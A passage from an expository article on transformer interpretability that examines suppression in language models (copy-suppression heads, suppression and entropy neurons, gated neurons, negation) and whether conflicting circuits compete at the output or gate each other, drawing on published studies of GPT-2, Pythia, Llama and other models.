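In copy suppression, the leading candidate indirectly lowers its own score instead of weakening its rivals as it would in a winner-take-all circuit. It is as if one unit in the two-unit circuit inhibited itself. "Mary" still scores highest in the indirect-object task, but its lead is smaller than it would be without the negative heads.

Copy suppression therefore shrinks a lead, which is the reverse of what the second test requires. It doesn't meet the first test either. The name movers in layer 9 have already written to the residual stream when L10H7 reads it, and L10H7 counteracts their output without making them less active. The size of its contribution depends on the strength of the prediction it counteracts.

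The negative head L10H7 may inhibit a later one, L11H10. By lowering "Mary", L10H7 leaves less of a prediction for L11H10 to respond to, so L11H10 suppresses less. McDougall and colleagues estimated that this route accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on prediction error, but found little sign of it in the KL divergence. This inhibition is also one reason ablating one of these heads can give misleading results. Both heads lower the same token, so this is not a contest between alternatives.

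A likely benefit of lowering the leader is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model gives a repeated word a probability of 0.9 in situations where the word is correct only 70 per cent of the time. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. With one alternative, the average penalties are:

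at 0.9: 0.7 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 2.30 = 0.76

at 0.7: 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.61

A head that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.7 increases the penalty on seven predictions out of ten, but reduces it enough on the other three that the average falls. L10H7 has a similar record. McDougall and colleagues found that it harms almost as many predictions as it helps, but reduces error on average. But several other heads in the later layers also harm a large share of predictions, so this pattern alone doesn't identify a calibrating head.

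Direct measurements support the idea better. Most heads in GPT-2 small make the model's predictions more concentrated and more overconfident. L10H7 has the strongest opposite effect of any head, and L11H10 also has a noticeable one. Given this role, removing L10H7's direct effect should make the model more overconfident, but the paper reports that the model goes from net overconfident to net underconfident.

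That reported shift is hard to reconcile with the other measurements, since removing a head that reduces overconfidence should leave a model more overconfident. Calibration remains the most likely benefit, but its size is uncertain. A benefit in the finished model also doesn't explain why training produced the head. McDougall and colleagues suggest two other possible origins. Negative heads may form to correct crude copying by earlier layers, or to cancel a tendency to repeat the current token in models that use the same vectors to read and score tokens. The second could not be the whole explanation, because they also found weaker copy suppression in models that use separate vectors.

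### Heads that lower a distractor

GPT-2 small also has heads that make it less likely to output "John", the wrong answer in the indirect-object task. Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the repeated subject. Earlier heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. The S-inhibition heads pass this information to the last position, where it changes the name movers' queries so that both mentions of "John" get lower attention scores.

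Because softmax normalizes the attention scores, lowering one token's score raises the weight on the others. Suppose a name mover scores "Mary" and the two mentions of "John" equally, so each gets a third of its attention. If the S-inhibition heads lower both scores for "John" by 2, the weight on "Mary" rises to 0.79 and the weight on each "John" falls to 0.11, although the score for "Mary" has not changed. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' signals to the name movers' queries with signals from prompts containing unrelated names, the correct name's lead shrank.

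The S-inhibition heads inhibit the name movers by reducing their attention to "John". This biases the soft winner-take-all competition inside the name movers and, unlike copy suppression, helps the winner. But the signal against "John" comes from the name's repetition, not from the strength of "Mary", so the two names do not suppress each other.

A head can also lower a distractor's logit directly. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed such heads through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved versions each. Early in training, the models do worse than chance at choosing between the two names. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the right name higher on only 31.7 per cent of prompts, even though its prediction error on general text was falling steadily. The dip also appeared in nine other training runs of that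 size with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights.

Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the dip to heads that copy the repeated name. They replaced these heads' outputs at the last position with averages from prompts in which no name was repeated. The correct name's lead over the repeated one improved by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. When they changed only the information these heads read at the first mention of the name, the heads' support moved towards the substituted name, which is good evidence that they copy.

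They then found the head whose replacement did most damage in each finished model and looked at the same head at the low point.

| Model | Attention to second mention, low point to end | Strength of writing against the name, low point to end | Loss of lead when replaced at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.009 to 0.93 | 0.03 to 6.22 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.06 to 0.34 | 0.005 to 2.10 | 1.76 |
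| Pythia 1B | 0.01 to 0.53 | 0.03 to 7.27 | 1.59 |

In the 160M model, the head's attention to the second mention rose from under 1 per cent to 85 per cent within a thousand training steps, as the model began to recover. In the finished model, the head supplies about 70 per cent of the right name's average lead of 3.79. Other components also contribute, since the three models still chose the right name on 78, 90 and 99 per cent of prompts when the head was replaced.

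Dahiya and Blondin also copied each head's final parameters into the early model and changed nothing else. This switched the average preference to the right name in all three models, and closed 35, 68 and 41 per cent of the gap between the early and final leads. The early models therefore lacked the suppressing head but already had much of what it depends on.

At the low point the repeated name is ahead of the right one, so a head that lowers it lowers the leader of the pair. By the end of training the right name would win on most prompts without the head's help, yet the head still attends to the repeated name. This suggests that, unlike L10H7, it responds to repetition rather than to which name is ahead. The researchers selected these heads because removing them hurt performance, so their results don't show when heads that lower the correct answer form. They found that copying develops before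 suppression, which fits the idea that suppression develops to correct crude copying, but they did not test why training follows that order.

Lowering the repeated name's score increases the correct name's lead, as the second test requires. But this doesn't meet the first test, because the experiment doesn't show that the copying heads become less active when the suppressing head becomes active. They may keep raising the repeated name's score while the suppressing head lowers it by more.

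### Opposition that does not follow the leader

A head can oppose the correct answer without reacting to a prediction. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) tested three Pythia models on short puzzles in which a hidden rule labels pairs of digits A or B. For example, one rule assigns A when the digits add up to more than 7. The prompt shows four labelled pairs and asks for the label of a fifth. Among the heads that respond to the examples, Wang identified "writers", which support the correct label, and "cancellers", which oppose it.

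Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across the six combinations of model and rule type. In the 410M model on one rule type, removing the writers reduced the correct label's lead by 0.25, and removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29. Removing both left the lead unchanged, so ablating them only as a group would have suggested that they had no effect.

On these puzzles, the writers and cancellers mostly just add their contributions to the total. In all six settings, the effect of removing both groups was close to the sum of the separate effects, with a difference of at most 0.09. If the cancellers only responded to what the writers predicted, removing the writers would have switched off the cancellers too, and removing both groups would have had the same effect as removing the writers alone. Most cancellers have a writer in an earlier layer, so they could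 have responded to one.

The cancellers also do more than suppress. One group that opposed the correct label on the digit puzzles strongly supported the correct answer when the 410M model had to produce antonyms. The gains in accuracy also need some caution, because the models started at only 55 to 61 per cent on a choice between two labels, so the correct label was often not the leader. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their averages instead of zero, accuracy changed by anything from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 7.4, though the cancellers' effect on the correct label's lead had the same sign under both methods.

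### Negation

Suppression seems like a natural way for a model to handle negation. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could raise the scores of all animals and then lower those of amphibians. Alternatively, it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly raises answers such as "mammal". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for both methods in the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

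The researchers found that early attention layers carry information about "not" to the position of the phrase it negates. Attention in the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama, then carries the result to the last position. For each of these middle attention layers, the researchers used the logit lens to list the ten tokens it raised most and the ten it lowered most, and had another language model judge whether the tokens were related to the phrase. In more than 80 per cent of examples, at least one layer raised a token that fitted the phrase with "not", such as "solid" for "not gas". In just over 30 per cent, at least one layer lowered a token related to the phrase without "not".

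Building an alternative therefore appears more often than suppressing the original. The comparison is rough because a single related token at any of nine layers was enough to count, and it measures how often each method appears, not how much each contributes. More tokens also fit "not gas" than "gas", which makes evidence of building an alternative easier to find.

A model can have a working method for handling negation and still answer wrongly. Six open models, including these two, gave the correct answer a higher logit than the wrong one on only 45 to 58 per cent of negated prompts, although adding the negation shifted the scores in the right direction on at least 95 per cent. Zhou and colleagues attributed many of the errors to attention in later layers that raises words associated with the phrase, so that "amphibian" leads to "frog" despite the "not". This late attention had outweighed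 the earlier negation signal without erasing it. When they let the later attention layers read only the first and current tokens, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent for Llama and from 45.2 to 65.9 per cent for Mistral.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found a different kind of suppression when they asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They studied Google's Gemma 3 12B most closely. One of its heads, L31H13, normally attends to words like "Spain" and helps retrieve "Madrid". Under negation, its attention to those words falls from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent when the model succeeds in changing its answer. "Madrid" therefore loses support because the head that promotes it is inhibited, whereas L10H7 lowers a candidate by writing against it. Other heads promote city names in general, and certain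 MLP neurons promote particular cities such as "Paris".

When the model fails and answers "Madrid" anyway, the head's attention falls only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent. Eight models, including the commercial systems GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, repeated between 37 and 71 per cent of their originally correct answers under negation. The open models failed more often when they had been more confident of their original answer. Copy suppression gets stronger as the leading prediction gets stronger, but the correction for negation evidently doesn't increase enough to match it. After Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma to make larger corrections to more confident answers, the share of answers it changed rose from 58 to 97 per cent on the type of question used in training and from 47 to 85 per cent on other types.

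They interpret the failures mainly as suppression that is too weak, but their own interventions suggest that, for repeated answers, strengthening a rival matters more. When Gemma had repeated its answer, further weakening that answer's support by removing what the selected heads retrieved from words like "Spain" changed the answer only 5 per cent of the time. Raising a rival by doubling the effect of negation on the selected neurons changed it 41 per cent of the time, and doing both changed it 42 per cent of the time.

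## Neurons that lower particular tokens or overall confidence

L10H7 has to find a token in the text before it can lower that token's score. An MLP neuron reads only one position and has a fixed output vector, so it changes the scores of the same tokens every time it is active. Some neurons lower the scores of a narrow group of tokens, such as years. Others lower the model's confidence without changing the order of the candidates.

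### Reading a neuron's effect from its weights

A neuron with activation a and output vector w_out adds a·w_out to the residual stream. To score the tokens, the model multiplies the final stream by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token. Multiplying the same matrix by the output vector gives the neuron's direct effect on every logit:

change in logits = a · W_U w_out

This leaves out the final rescaling of the residual stream and the neuron's effects on later layers, so it is most accurate near the end of the model.

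The result is a list of about 50,000 numbers per neuron. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) summarises each list by its variance, kurtosis and skew. Variance measures how widely the effects spread. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest (a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3). Skew is positive when those outliers lie above the rest and negative when they lie below. Three invented neurons in a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens illustrate the differences.

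| Effect on the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 10 tokens by 1 | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 | Prediction neuron |
| Lowers 10 tokens by 1 | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 | Suppression neuron |
| Raises 500 tokens by 1, lowers 500 by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Partition neuron |

In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, one prediction neuron raises the years from 1700 to 2050. One suppression neuron lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and one partition neuron raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the others.

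Skew is a better guide than the sign of any single entry, because softmax responds only to differences between logits. In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, lowering ten tokens' logits by 1 produces the same probabilities as raising the other 990 by 1, and both changes have the same skew.

### The late rise in suppression

Gurnee and colleagues applied these measures to five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random starting weights. Prediction neurons become steadily more common from about halfway through the layers. At the very end, suppression neurons abruptly become much more numerous. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same pattern. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and score output tokens, but Pythia uses separate ones, so the shared vectors are not the cause.

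Suppression neurons are far more active when the next token actually belongs to the set they lower. A neuron that lowers the logits of years, for example, is often active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it responds when a year is plausible but not certain. Many neurons raise the logits of years and many others lower them, so the researchers propose that these neurons form an ensemble. Each neuron makes a partly independent estimate, and the sum is better calibrated than any single estimate. If prediction neurons add 3 to the logit of a year and suppression neurons subtract 1, the odds of that year rise by a factor of about 7 instead of 20.

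The evidence for the ensemble is indirect, since it comes from when the neurons are active and how many there are. It still counts against winner-take-all, because groups that silenced each other would seldom be active together, and these two groups appear to be active together when a year is likely.

These roles may form fairly early in training. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if some neuron in each of the other copies responded to similar inputs. Almost all the universal neurons in later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. Universal neurons made up 4.74 per cent of all neurons a quarter of the way through and 5.71 per cent at three quarters. In the last two layers, more than 90 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one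 checkpoint remained universal at a later one.

Nandan and colleagues did not count suppression neurons separately, so the claim that these neurons appear early is an inference. They also report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons, about 94 per cent of the model's neurons, barely changed its predictions. That result would be remarkable, and it needs checking.

### Neurons that can add or subtract

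In GPT-2, a strongly active neuron always adds its output vector. Most newer models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the stream x:

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The second reading, which multiplies the result, can be positive or negative, so the same neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. A neuron with the weights of a suppression neuron therefore promotes the tokens it would otherwise suppress whenever its activation is negative.

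In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) examined the components that contribute most to a model's prediction. Negative activations were common among these components in two gated models, at 47 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 48 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B, while GPT-2 had none. Oskin then amplified individual components and checked whether the tokens identified from their output weights moved as expected. For components with negative activations, expectations that ignored the sign of the activation were right only 4 to 11 per cent of the time. Expectations that included the sign were right 96 to 97 per cent of the time across all components.

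*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared what neurons detect with what they write in 12 models. Enrichment neurons detect a direction and add more of it, while depletion neurons detect a direction and remove some of it. In every model, enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers, and the last few layers lean towards depletion. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons, and half of those in layers 7 to 11, write to a direction they detect. Most of these are a form of enrichment neuron.

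A depletion neuron weakens the same signal that activates it, much as copy suppression does, so it does not help one candidate token suppress another. The evidence comes from weights, without ablations. The labels are also approximate. For example, one depletion neuron in the open model OLMo-7B usually removes the direction for "again", but reinforces it when "again" is only weakly present.

Some neurons have different effects depending on whether their activation is positive or negative. Another neuron in OLMo-7B raises the score of "when" if its activation is negative, which happens when the residual stream contains time-related words but not yet "when". If the time-related words are missing too, its activation is positive and it lowers the score of "when" further. The label "suppression neuron" fits this neuron only when its activation is positive.

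The two roles exclude each other, because an activation cannot be positive and negative at once. This resembles a winner-take-all choice, but the neuron changes roles gradually, whereas a winner-take-all circuit would jump from one to the other. If the Swish term is 3 and the second reading falls from 0.1 to −0.1, the activation falls from 0.3 to −0.3. Neither role has much effect when the activation is near zero.

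### Negative weights that suppress nothing

Even with the right sign, a large negative weight may have no function. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), an Anthropic study, expresses a one-layer transformer of 2.9 million parameters as direct connections, called virtual weights, between tokens, positions, features and logits. The product W_U w_out is a set of virtual weights. The model has 4,096 tokens but its residual stream has only 256 dimensions, so the directions for different tokens overlap, and strengthening one connection changes others. Interference weights are the connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

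The clearest example is the largest weight from the token "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", to the logits. This weight is positive and raises the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so it makes the prediction worse whenever it changes the output. Overlapping directions can produce negative weights in the same way.

To find the weights that matter, Turner and colleagues estimated how much the output would change if each one were removed. They called this effectiveness. For a weight w that acts directly on a token's logit, it is:

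effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

Here s is the activity of the source and p is the token's probability. If a connection lowers a token's logit by 2, its effectiveness is 0.5 when the token has a probability of 0.5, but only 0.0002 when the probability is 0.0001, because the token was already very unlikely. One feature in the model responds to Chinese text and has strong negative weights to " European" and " fran". Those weights make sense, but they can affect the output only where such tokens still have some probability.

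Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the weights raised the model's prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, from 3.38 nats. Negative weights account for about 31 per cent of the total effectiveness, so many of them matter. Effectiveness was a far better guide to pruning than size for every kind of connection except negative weights from features to logits. Size may therefore be less misleading for suppression than the "utions" example suggests.

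The same model contains negative weights that do inhibit a feature. The feature is active on newlines in computer code, and attention supplies much of the evidence that the text is code. Other whitespace tokens receive a similar amount of that evidence, but their negative weights to the feature raise the amount it needs to become active, so it stays off or only weakly active on them. This inhibition is not competition between features, because it comes from the input token.

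### Lowering confidence without choosing a token

An influential neuron can also seem unimportant when judged by how its output weights directly affect the logits. In one copy of GPT-2 medium, neuron 945 in the last layer has a smaller spread of effects on the logits than any other neuron in the model. But its weights are the fifteenth-largest, even though training penalises large weights. A neuron in the last layer can influence only the final prediction, so this one must do so other than by directly raising some tokens' logits relative to others.

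Gurnee and colleagues attributed this to the final rescaling, which divides the stream by a measure of its size. The neuron adds a long vector in a direction that has almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding matrix. This makes the stream larger, so the division shrinks the components that do affect the logits. Suppose the useful part of the stream has length 10 and the neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it. The combined length is 20, so rescaling halves the logits.

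| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |

The ranking is unchanged, but the top token's probability falls from 0.87 to 0.67. Researchers call these entropy neurons because entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread.

To test the idea, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly high values and did the same to 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The entropy neuron increased the size of the residual stream and the entropy of the prediction much more than the random neurons did, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. A neuron in the second-to-last layer writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes predictions more confident. GPT-2 small has a similar pair with even stronger effects.

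The experiment shows that these neurons can change confidence, but not that the model uses them when it is uncertain. The imposed activations may differ from those that occur on ordinary text. In some cases, a higher activation of the entropy neuron lowered entropy.

An entropy neuron reduces the leading token's advantage, whichever token that is. A neuron with the opposite effect increases it. For example, doubling logits of 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability to 0.98. The neuron would do the same for any leading token, and it does not make the components that support the other tokens less active, so this is not winner-take-all competition, although it could look like it if one measured only the probabilities.

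The study also found neurons that inhibit attention heads through the attention sink. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, attending to the first token produces an output 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. Neuron 3594 in layer 4 makes one head in layer 5 attend more to the first token, which shrinks the head's output. Removing the neuron's contribution from the head's input increased the output. The neuron inhibits the head but does not compete with it, because the two do not represent alternatives.

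### Counting letters

Late suppression might explain why models fail at tasks even when they have the information they need. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how many times a letter appears in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and accuracy was close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered "1", while LLaMA-3.2-3B gave the three answers about equally often.

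The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the count from the model's activations. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80 per cent accurate in most layers of every model, even on words they had not seen in training. In Qwen2.5-3B, they were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, and stayed below 80 per cent, so some information is lost between these two positions.

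Datta and colleagues looked for suppression by applying the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. They tracked the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the correct answer, and attributed any increase in this difference to the component that had just been applied.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4 points | negligible |
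| Attention heads in the last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
| MLP in the last layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

The researchers call these components a negative circuit that suppresses the correct answer. The same pattern appeared in larger models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and in versions trained to follow instructions.

The figures do not establish suppression, because the gap also widens when a component promotes the wrong answer. Suppose the wrong answer "1" has a probability of 0.40, the correct answer "2" has 0.35, and all other tokens together have 0.25. If a component adds 1 to the logit of "1" and leaves every other logit unchanged, the probabilities of "1" and "2" become 0.64 and 0.21, so the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.44.

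The choice of prompts is also a problem, because the model answered all of them wrongly. The wrong answer must therefore be more probable than the right one after the last layer. If neither answer had much probability in earlier layers, the gap between them had to appear in the late layers. This matters most for LLaMA, whose answers were close to random.

Activation patching gave weaker evidence. For Qwen, the researchers changed the word or letter in the prompt, then copied components' activity from the original prompt into the changed one. Copying one late attention head's activity moved the model away from the original correct answer by 10 to 15 per cent of the difference between the two prompts, so that head seems to oppose the correct answer relative to the other counts. A more direct test would be to ablate the late components and see whether the correct count became the model's top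 answer. So far, the results fit a default answer such as "1" outweighing a weak signal at least as well as they fit active suppression.

### Adding up the opposition

These studies examine selected neurons or tasks. Oskin instead counted the opposing contributions to each prediction in 18 models. Six were 12-layer models trained for the study, and the other twelve were existing models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

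The method treats each neuron, and each entry of an attention head's output, as a separate component. It multiplies the component's activation by the effect of its output vector on the predicted token's logit, measured relative to the average token. Adding up the positive contributions gives a supporting total P, and adding up the sizes of the negative ones gives an opposing total M. The net contribution is what remains:

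N = P − M

The paper's abstract puts the opposing total at a median of seven times "the mass carrying it". The introduction and methods make clear that this mass is the net contribution. It cannot be the supporting total, which must exceed the opposing total for any token with a positive net contribution. For example, if components add 80 to a token's logit and subtract 70, the net is 10, so the opposing total is seven times the net but seven eighths of the supporting total. In Oskin's main model, the opposing total is 20 times the net, or about 95 per cent of the supporting total.

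Most of the support and opposition therefore cancels out. In the main model, the 53 strongest of 46,080 components supply 90 per cent of the net support, while reaching 90 per cent of the supporting total takes 11,974. The figure of 53 is so small partly because of arithmetic. If one component adds 9 and another 71 add 1 each, against an opposition of 70, the first alone supplies 90 per cent of the net. But the strongest contributors do matter. In ablation tests, removing enough of them changed the answer on 73 per cent of predictions, and the median number required was 13. Removing the same number of random components rarely changed it.

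The opposition might still be aimed at the losing candidates. To test this, Oskin collected 100 pairs of text positions for each of six models. The two positions in a pair shared their last four tokens, but the model confidently predicted a different next token at each. The token that won at one position could then serve as the loser at the other. For comparison, Oskin also measured the opposition to another of the model's top 50 candidates and to a random token.

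| Model | M/P for the loser | M/P for another candidate | M/P for a random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| GPT-2 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Components lower the losing token's logit no more, relative to its support, than they lower another plausible candidate's. Removing the eight components that lowered it most raised its logit by 1.6 in GPT-2, but the same operation raised the other candidate's by 1.8. About half of the lowering in GPT-2, and three quarters in the main model, comes from the components' average activations rather than their response to the text.

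Oskin concludes that the opposing total is mostly a by-product of moving and organising information in the residual stream. A fixed linear transformation of the incoming stream accounts for 74 per cent of what a typical layer of the main model adds. This makes the explanation plausible, but it does not show that the opposing contributions come from moving and organising information.

These averages are compatible with specialised suppressors such as L10H7, which has much of its effect on a small share of predictions. Oskin also did not restrict the losing tokens to ones that had appeared earlier in the text. But given these results, the large opposing total is not evidence that such suppressors are everywhere.

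They also show little sign of winner-take-all competition at the output. The losing token's net contribution stayed positive in at least 95 per cent of pairs and was typically 63 to 84 per cent of the winner's. Its 16 strongest supporters still contributed 48 to 73 per cent as much as when it won. Some of them were less active, but the surrounding text also differed, so this does not show that the winner inhibited them. The winner led because its supporters contributed more, by a median of three to five logits. The loser's remaining score also still lowered the winner's probability, whereas a true winner-take-all circuit would have removed that influence.

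Oskin's accounting credits a component only for what it adds directly to the logits. It would not count a component as opposing a token if that component acted in an earlier layer by suppressing others that would have raised the token's logit, because the suppressed contributions would never reach the logits.

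## When two circuits push for different answers

When a losing token keeps much of its support, as in Oskin's experiments, the conflict is an output contest. Both circuits stay active and add to the final scores, and the answer with the larger total wins. A model can also settle a conflict earlier by gating, in which one circuit switches the other off before it affects the scores.

### Adding up or switching off

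Suppose a user asks a chatbot which sport Michael Jordan plays. One circuit supports "Basketball", and another supports "I", the first word of an apology for not knowing. In an output contest, the answer circuit adds 7 to the logit of "Basketball" and the apology circuit adds 6 to the logit of "I", so the model outputs "Basketball" with a probability of 0.73.

Under gating, the answer circuit also subtracts 8 from the apology circuit's input. That input is still 6, but activity cannot go below zero:

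apology activity = max(0, 6 − 8) = 0

An observer who measures and ablates the two circuits would find the following.

| Measurement | Output contest | Gating |
|---|---|---|
| Apology circuit's activity | 6 | 0 |
| Probability of "Basketball" | 0.73 | 0.999 |
| Probability of "Basketball" without the apology circuit | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Apology circuit's activity without the answer circuit | 6 | 6 |
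| Probability of "I" without the answer circuit | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Removing the answer circuit produces an apology under both the contest and gating, so the changed output doesn't show which one occurred. The apology circuit's activity does, because it stays at 6 in the contest but rises from 0 to 6 under gating. Both can also occur together. If the answer circuit subtracted only 4 from the apology circuit's activity, leaving 2, the apology circuit would still compete at the output.

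Gating meets the first criterion for winner-take-all, because one circuit lowers the other's activity, but the stronger circuit doesn't always win. In this example, the answer circuit inhibits the apology circuit but is not inhibited by it, so an answer circuit with a strength of only 7 would silence an apology circuit with an input of 7.5.

### A false statement against a stored fact

In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu, Jin and colleagues studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. They used 10,000 such prompts for GPT-2 small and another 10,000 for Pythia 6.9B. GPT-2 favoured the false word 96 per cent of the time and Pythia about 70 per cent.

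In GPT-2, the heads that most favour the false word are L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10. The first three are the name movers from the indirect-object task. The main heads favouring the true word are L10H7 and L11H10, the two copy-suppression heads, which account for about 70 per cent of the total push from heads towards it. They also attend to "Google", and lower its logit by an average of 1.13 and 1.05 respectively, without raising the logit of "Apple".

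Ortu and colleagues found that ablating these two heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. Multiplying the heads' attention to the false word by five instead raised the share to about 50 per cent. The same change to three heads in Pythia raised its share from 30 to about 50 per cent. The support for the true word was therefore strong enough to produce the true answer in many cases once the false word's score had dropped, as an output contest predicts. If the false statement had switched recall off, lowering the score of "Google" would not have been enough to produce "Apple".

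Two groups at the University of Amsterdam re-examined these results in 2025. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found a problem with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts the model could complete correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 ranked the true word first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. The main findings still held in both models after Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts again. When GPT-2 chose either the true or the false word, multiplying the two heads' attention by five raised the share of true answers from 5 to 46 per cent.

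The pattern was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model of similar size to Pythia. One head stood out for favouring the false word, while support for the true word was spread over many heads. Switching off that head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the true word, raised true answers only from 15 to at most 22 per cent. The important heads may be less specialised in Llama, or the logit lens may fail to find them. About half of both words' final logits appeared only in the last layer, which the analysis did not explain.

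The wording of the prompt also mattered a lot. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 gave the true answer about half the time, without changes to any attention head. Much of the false word's original advantage therefore came from repeating a sentence almost word for word, which encourages copying.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found that 62 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts contained the true answer in the subject's name, as "Honda Aviator" does. A model can answer such a prompt by copying "Honda", so the conflict may be between two words it could copy. When the heads' attention was multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71 per cent of these prompts. For the others, it gave the true answer only 23 per cent of the time and neither word 45 per cent of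 the time. Making the false word less likely does little good when the model has only weak support for the true one.

Campregher and colleagues then tested whether the heads suppress only falsehoods or anything copied from the prompt. They replaced the false statement with the true one, so the model only had to repeat the correct answer from the prompt. Strengthening the heads should make that answer less likely only if they suppress copying in general. In GPT-2, the share of true answers fell below 90 per cent when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention by five, and below 70 per cent when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia's share also fell below 70 per cent at ten, and the model often answered "the" or "also" instead.

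The heads therefore suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true, as copy suppression would predict. They favour the true answer in the original experiment only because the word available to copy is false. Strengthening them to make a model more truthful would also make it worse at using correct information in a prompt.

Which answer a head favours can also depend on the topic. In Pythia 6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that L24H5 favours the false word when the answer is a place and the true word when it is a language. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites similar findings by Li and colleagues, in which heads that seemed to favour either the memorised answer or the one in the context switched roles when the conflict changed slightly. The total of all contributions can therefore determine the output even when no head always favours the same kind of answer.

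How well a model learned the fact also affects the result. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), when the prompt and the model's memory both clearly influence the answer, the odds of following the prompt fall by 31 to 40 per cent for each unit increase in the logarithm of the fact's popularity. This gradual shift is only weak evidence for an output contest, because a graded form of gating could produce the same behaviour.

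### Two facts in the same memory

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained contradictory facts into models, so that the conflict did not involve the prompt. They wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people and gave half of the people a second version that differed in one detail, such as their university. They trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on these biographies, along with comparison models trained on only one version of each.

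In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both the conflicted model and its comparison model became more certain of an answer through the middle layers. From layer 40, the comparison model became still more certain, while the conflicted model became less certain as probability moved to competing tokens. This late shift shows that the competing tokens had not been suppressed. The other three models showed the same pattern near their last layers.

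For each person, Pham and colleagues found the 30 heads that contributed most to each of the two facts. Multiplying the output of the losing fact's heads by five switched the answer in 84 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Zeroing the winning fact's heads switched it in only 43 to 65 per cent. Some heads supported both facts, and zeroing only the winning fact's other heads switched the answer in 67 to 99 per cent of cases. For real facts that change over time or are disputed, amplification switched the answer less often, in 48 to 78 per cent of cases, and fewer heads supported just one answer.

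The researchers also looked for a set of heads that settles conflicts in general. They replaced the outputs of the heads that recurred across at least half the people, which switched few answers in GPT-2 XL and at most about half in the other models. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two facts and the stronger signal wins, though they note that their search could have missed a shared circuit. An output contest explains these results well, but the switched answers alone also fit gating. To rule out gating, they would have to ablate the winning heads and check that the losing heads' activity stays the same.

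### Known names and the default refusal

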